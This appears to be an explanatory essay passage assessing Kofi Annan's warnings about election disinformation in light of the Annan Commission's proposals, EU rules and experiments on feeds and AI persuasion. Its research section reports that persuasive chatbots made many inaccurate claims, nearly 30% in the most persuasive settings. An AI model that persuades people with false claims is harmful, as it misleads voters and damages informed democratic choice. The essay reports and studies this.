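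In their view, organised disinformation and hate speech endanger elections in countries that are already divided. In Stanford CDDRL's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman linked this danger to the 2012 commission's idea of mutual security, which propaganda can destroy by convincing one party's supporters that their opponents will not respect the rules. The commission expected newer democracies in Africa, Asia and Latin America to be especially vulnerable, since many have deep divisions, low trust and partisan media.

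### What the commission recommended

The most detailed of the report's thirteen recommendations concern political advertising. To make microtargeting visible to the public, the commission wanted governments to require platforms to publish each advertisement with its buyer, cost and targeting criteria. It also asked for a legal minimum audience size for targeted advertisements, and a ban on digital political advertising for at least 48 hours before a vote.

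All this depends on a definition of political advertising, which the commission wanted legislators, not companies, to write. Political advertising is hard to define. A definition limited to candidates' advertisements would miss the divisive messages about immigration and race that Russian operatives bought in 2016. A broad one may also cover a razor commercial that refers to sexual harassment, or a newspaper's paid promotion of its election reporting.

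Other recommendations covered the businesses that serve campaigns and election offices. Cambridge Analytica had rebranded and carried on, so the commission proposed international standards for political consultants, with government certification and a ban on those who broke the rules. It also wanted a code of conduct for companies that sell voting and registration equipment, covering security, voters' privacy and honest bidding. Donors would help a country with its elections only if its suppliers had signed the code. The code went beyond the original plan, as O'Brien had reported a consensus in spring 2018 that the commission should leave the administration of elections, including voting machines, to organisations with more experience of them.

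The commission asked the platforms to form a coalition against threats to elections, like the ones they already had against terrorism and child exploitation, because a false story that starts on one service soon spreads to others. It also asked for early warning systems, with staff who spoke local languages and human review of posts before they went viral. It proposed standing cybersecurity teams that the UN or a regional body could send to an election authority on request. This was similar to Annan's suggestion to Facebook, except that a public body would probably employ the experts. The commission also proposed a narrower version of his idea of international norms, a convention among democracies to separate legitimate help with another country's elections from unlawful interference.

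One recommendation seems to conflict with the commission's reasoning. Its members warned against making profit-seeking companies the "arbiters of truth", but they also wanted platforms to sell advertisements only to candidates who had pledged to avoid deceptive practices, and to reject advertisements that broke the pledge. Stedman answered that candidates would have accepted the standard themselves. But someone at the company would still have to decide whether an advertisement "grotesquely distorts the facts".

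The report gives more space to artificial intelligence than Annan's own texts do, though still not much. The commission listed deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, among the practices that candidates should renounce. It also cautioned that automated moderation had particular limitations where English was not the main language.

The Kofi Annan Commission cited Mexico as a working example and called its approach "ground-breaking and effective". Annan had praised the country's agreements with Facebook, Twitter and Google in May 2018. More than 60 organisations joined a fact-checking project there, which answered 400 inquiries from the public, and the electoral institute's own system identified 217 cases of political disinformation on election day. These figures do not show how many voters changed their minds.

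### What governments and companies adopted

The closest matches are in EU law. The advertising regulation includes a legal definition and most of the disclosure the commission wanted, but not a minimum audience size or a ban on advertising just before a vote. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, which was another of the commission's main demands. The commission met European officials during its work, but many others were asking for similar rules, so these meetings alone do not show that it influenced EU law.

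Neither EU law certifies political consultants or creates a code for election vendors. The commission had proposed a coalition of platforms that would cooperate regularly against disinformation and hate speech in general. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord to work together, but only against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

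The Kofi Annan Foundation now lists the commission as completed, and its recent publications on democracy concern other subjects. It has published a paper on migration, and in October 2025 it held a roundtable on world trade as part of the Athens Democracy Forum, where Annan had lectured in 2017. The foundation's other listed election and democracy projects are the Electoral Integrity Initiative, a programme on accountability in government and a prize for young democratic leaders. It does not describe any of them as work on artificial intelligence.

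## What evidence since 2018 shows about his warnings

When Annan spoke in Munich, outside researchers had little data on what people saw on social media or how it affected them. Since then, they have compared people's feeds with their survey answers, altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers and, more recently, had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. The results support some of his warnings much better than others. Most of this work took place in the United States and Britain, so it is weak evidence about the poorer democracies he thought most exposed.

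### Russian posts and American votes

Facebook's figure of 126 million, which Annan had cited, is the number of Americans who may have been exposed to Russian content. It does not measure how many noticed a post or changed their minds. Twitter published a count of views instead, 288 million in two and a half months, which includes the same person again for every post viewed.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter users' exposure to the campaign with their opinions and votes. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American users repeatedly between April 2016 and the presidential election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected what the accounts these users followed had posted in the eight months before the vote, and looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had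 identified as Russian.

One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them probably favoured Donald Trump already. In the last month of the campaign, when the Russian accounts were busiest, the average feed contained about four of their posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

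Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter and changes in opinions or votes. Their main estimate was a drop of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% range from a drop of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. A gain of that size would be about equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, so the study does not rule out an effect that might matter in a close state. But Hillary Clinton would have needed to win several such states, and the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults.

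The researchers did not assign posts at random, could not tell which posts people read, and did not study Facebook or the effects of hacking. Still, their findings weaken the part of Annan's warning that relied on how many people the Russian campaign reached. Russia's attempt to interfere is well documented, but there is little evidence that its tweets changed many votes.

### Echo chambers and hostile posts

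Annan said that social media users were "gradually corralled" into echo chambers, which fostered polarisation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested both halves of the claim during the 2020 American election. They began with data on all adults in the United States who used Facebook at least once a month, about 231 million people. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users, or about 46 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. A minority of users were therefore in echo chambers in Annan's sense. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

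The researchers randomly divided 23,377 volunteers into two groups. For three months, Facebook ranked like-minded sources lower in one group's feeds, which cut their share of the content to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the other group. The researchers found no measurable difference between the groups on any of eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The results were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Meta employees worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

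The volunteers whose feeds Facebook had changed saw fewer like-minded posts but responded to a larger proportion of those they did see. This suggests that people partly steer themselves towards like-minded posts.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that reordered posts by content instead of source. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used X, formerly Twitter, with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension could move any post that expressed at least four. Some volunteers saw far fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

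The volunteers rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of the study, reported that ratings rose by 2.11 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 among those who saw more. The researchers compared each shift with roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility. They measured the result the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had avoided removing anything from the feeds because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. Annan had the same concern about Germany's law, and reordering posts may be a milder remedy than deleting them.

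The two experiments tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources. Most of those posts had nothing to do with politics, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The extension on X targeted hostile political posts and cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Its users also saw much more political content, as about a third of the posts they viewed were about politics or social issues. Both results make sense if angry posts about opponents polarise people more than posts from like-minded sources do. Annan was therefore probably right that social media can increase polarisation, but his explanation, the echo chamber, has less support than the "fear and rage" he mentioned soon afterwards.

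### How X's algorithm changed opinions

A platform's software can also influence which accounts people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two for seven weeks.

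People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Among people who already used the algorithm, turning it off had no comparable effect on opinions.

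The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. This would be a kind of gradual corralling, in which the software shows users accounts that they then choose to keep following. It may also explain why researchers found no political effects when they switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, since the algorithms might already have influenced whom people followed.

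Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose that setting may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The results also cover only one platform during one summer, and the platform owner's preferences may affect what the algorithm promotes.

### Personal data and persuasive machines

Annan feared that personal data would help both manipulators and authoritarian governments. Experiments on persuasion can test only the fear about manipulation. A government can use AI to track dissidents without changing anyone's mind, so evidence that persuasion is difficult does not show that surveillance is less dangerous.

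Chatbots let researchers test how much personal data helps a persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Among participants contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

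Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others using details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to individual Americans were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

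These findings weaken the popular idea that a campaign with enough data can find the perfect argument for each voter. They leave other questions about microtargeting open, because a campaign can also use data to find undecided voters or to make a promise to one group that its opponents never hear about. Annan's call for transparency addresses such promises, and it would be reasonable even if tailoring an argument had no effect.

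The same experiments gave a better reason to worry about accuracy. An AI model, whose fact-checking the researchers validated against human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. That share tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, the chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

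The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Annan's advice to check sources becomes hard to follow when a single conversation produces 22 claims.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to the AEI, a Washington think tank. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts averaging about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reported.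 Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts.

By 2026 AI could also beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Debaters who returned and practised against the AI still lost, but they drew level when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

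Annan had warned of governments hiring armies of trolls. The 2026 researchers point out that AI could remove the shortage of human workers that has limited such operations. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Personal data turned out to matter less than Annan and many others feared. But persuasive chatbots, which he did not predict, make his general worry about manipulation more serious than it was in 2018.

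### The dispute over small effects

Sceptics can point to a long record of campaigns that changed very little. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chatbots do better in experiments, but a Trump supporter who moves four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale will usually still vote for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) also noted that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had agreed to take part, whereas outside an experiment many people would close the window, and the other side would be sending messages too. People may also become harder to persuade as they start to see chatbots as partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that this perception weakens chatbots' influence.

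The usual reply is that experiments are too short. One of the researchers who studied X's algorithm told PsyPost (2026) that its effects on political opinions were small by the usual conventions, at about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. But the researcher added that they had appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged that their three-month experiment could not measure the cumulative effects of years of Facebook use.

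This is a fair objection, but it does not show that the long-term effects are large. Influence can fade as well as accumulate, and more than half of the chatbots' effect had disappeared after a month. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for differences between newer and longer-term Facebook users and found none. That is only indirect evidence, because almost all of their volunteers had used the platform before the experiment.

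Experiments, however long they run, also cannot measure how social media affects a country as a whole, because they compare people who have the same politicians and newspapers. If social media rewards politicians for being more extreme, that affects both groups in an experiment, so comparing them will not reveal it. Annan's fear that leaders would lose the ability to compromise is partly about this kind of change, which none of these experiments tested.

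### When suspicion does the damage

Evidence of small effects does not weaken Annan's point that the mere possibility of manipulation can make people lose faith in elections. Eady and colleagues suggested that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". They thought the continuing argument over whether Trump's 2016 victory was legitimate might have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020, but they did not test this interpretation.

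The Facebook experiment, which ran through the 2020 vote and the dispute that followed, offers some indirect evidence. Reducing like-minded content made no measurable difference to participants' answers about election misconduct and the electoral system. Distrust of elections therefore probably has sources that a different Facebook feed would not remove, such as what politicians say about the result.

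In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round. Intelligence reports had described a coordinated TikTok campaign in his favour. Nobody could say how many votes the campaign had changed, but the suspicion of manipulation helped to stop the election, much as Annan had feared. Once voters doubt an election, cancelling it may be as hard for them to accept as letting the result stand, and the annulment gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to distrust the court.
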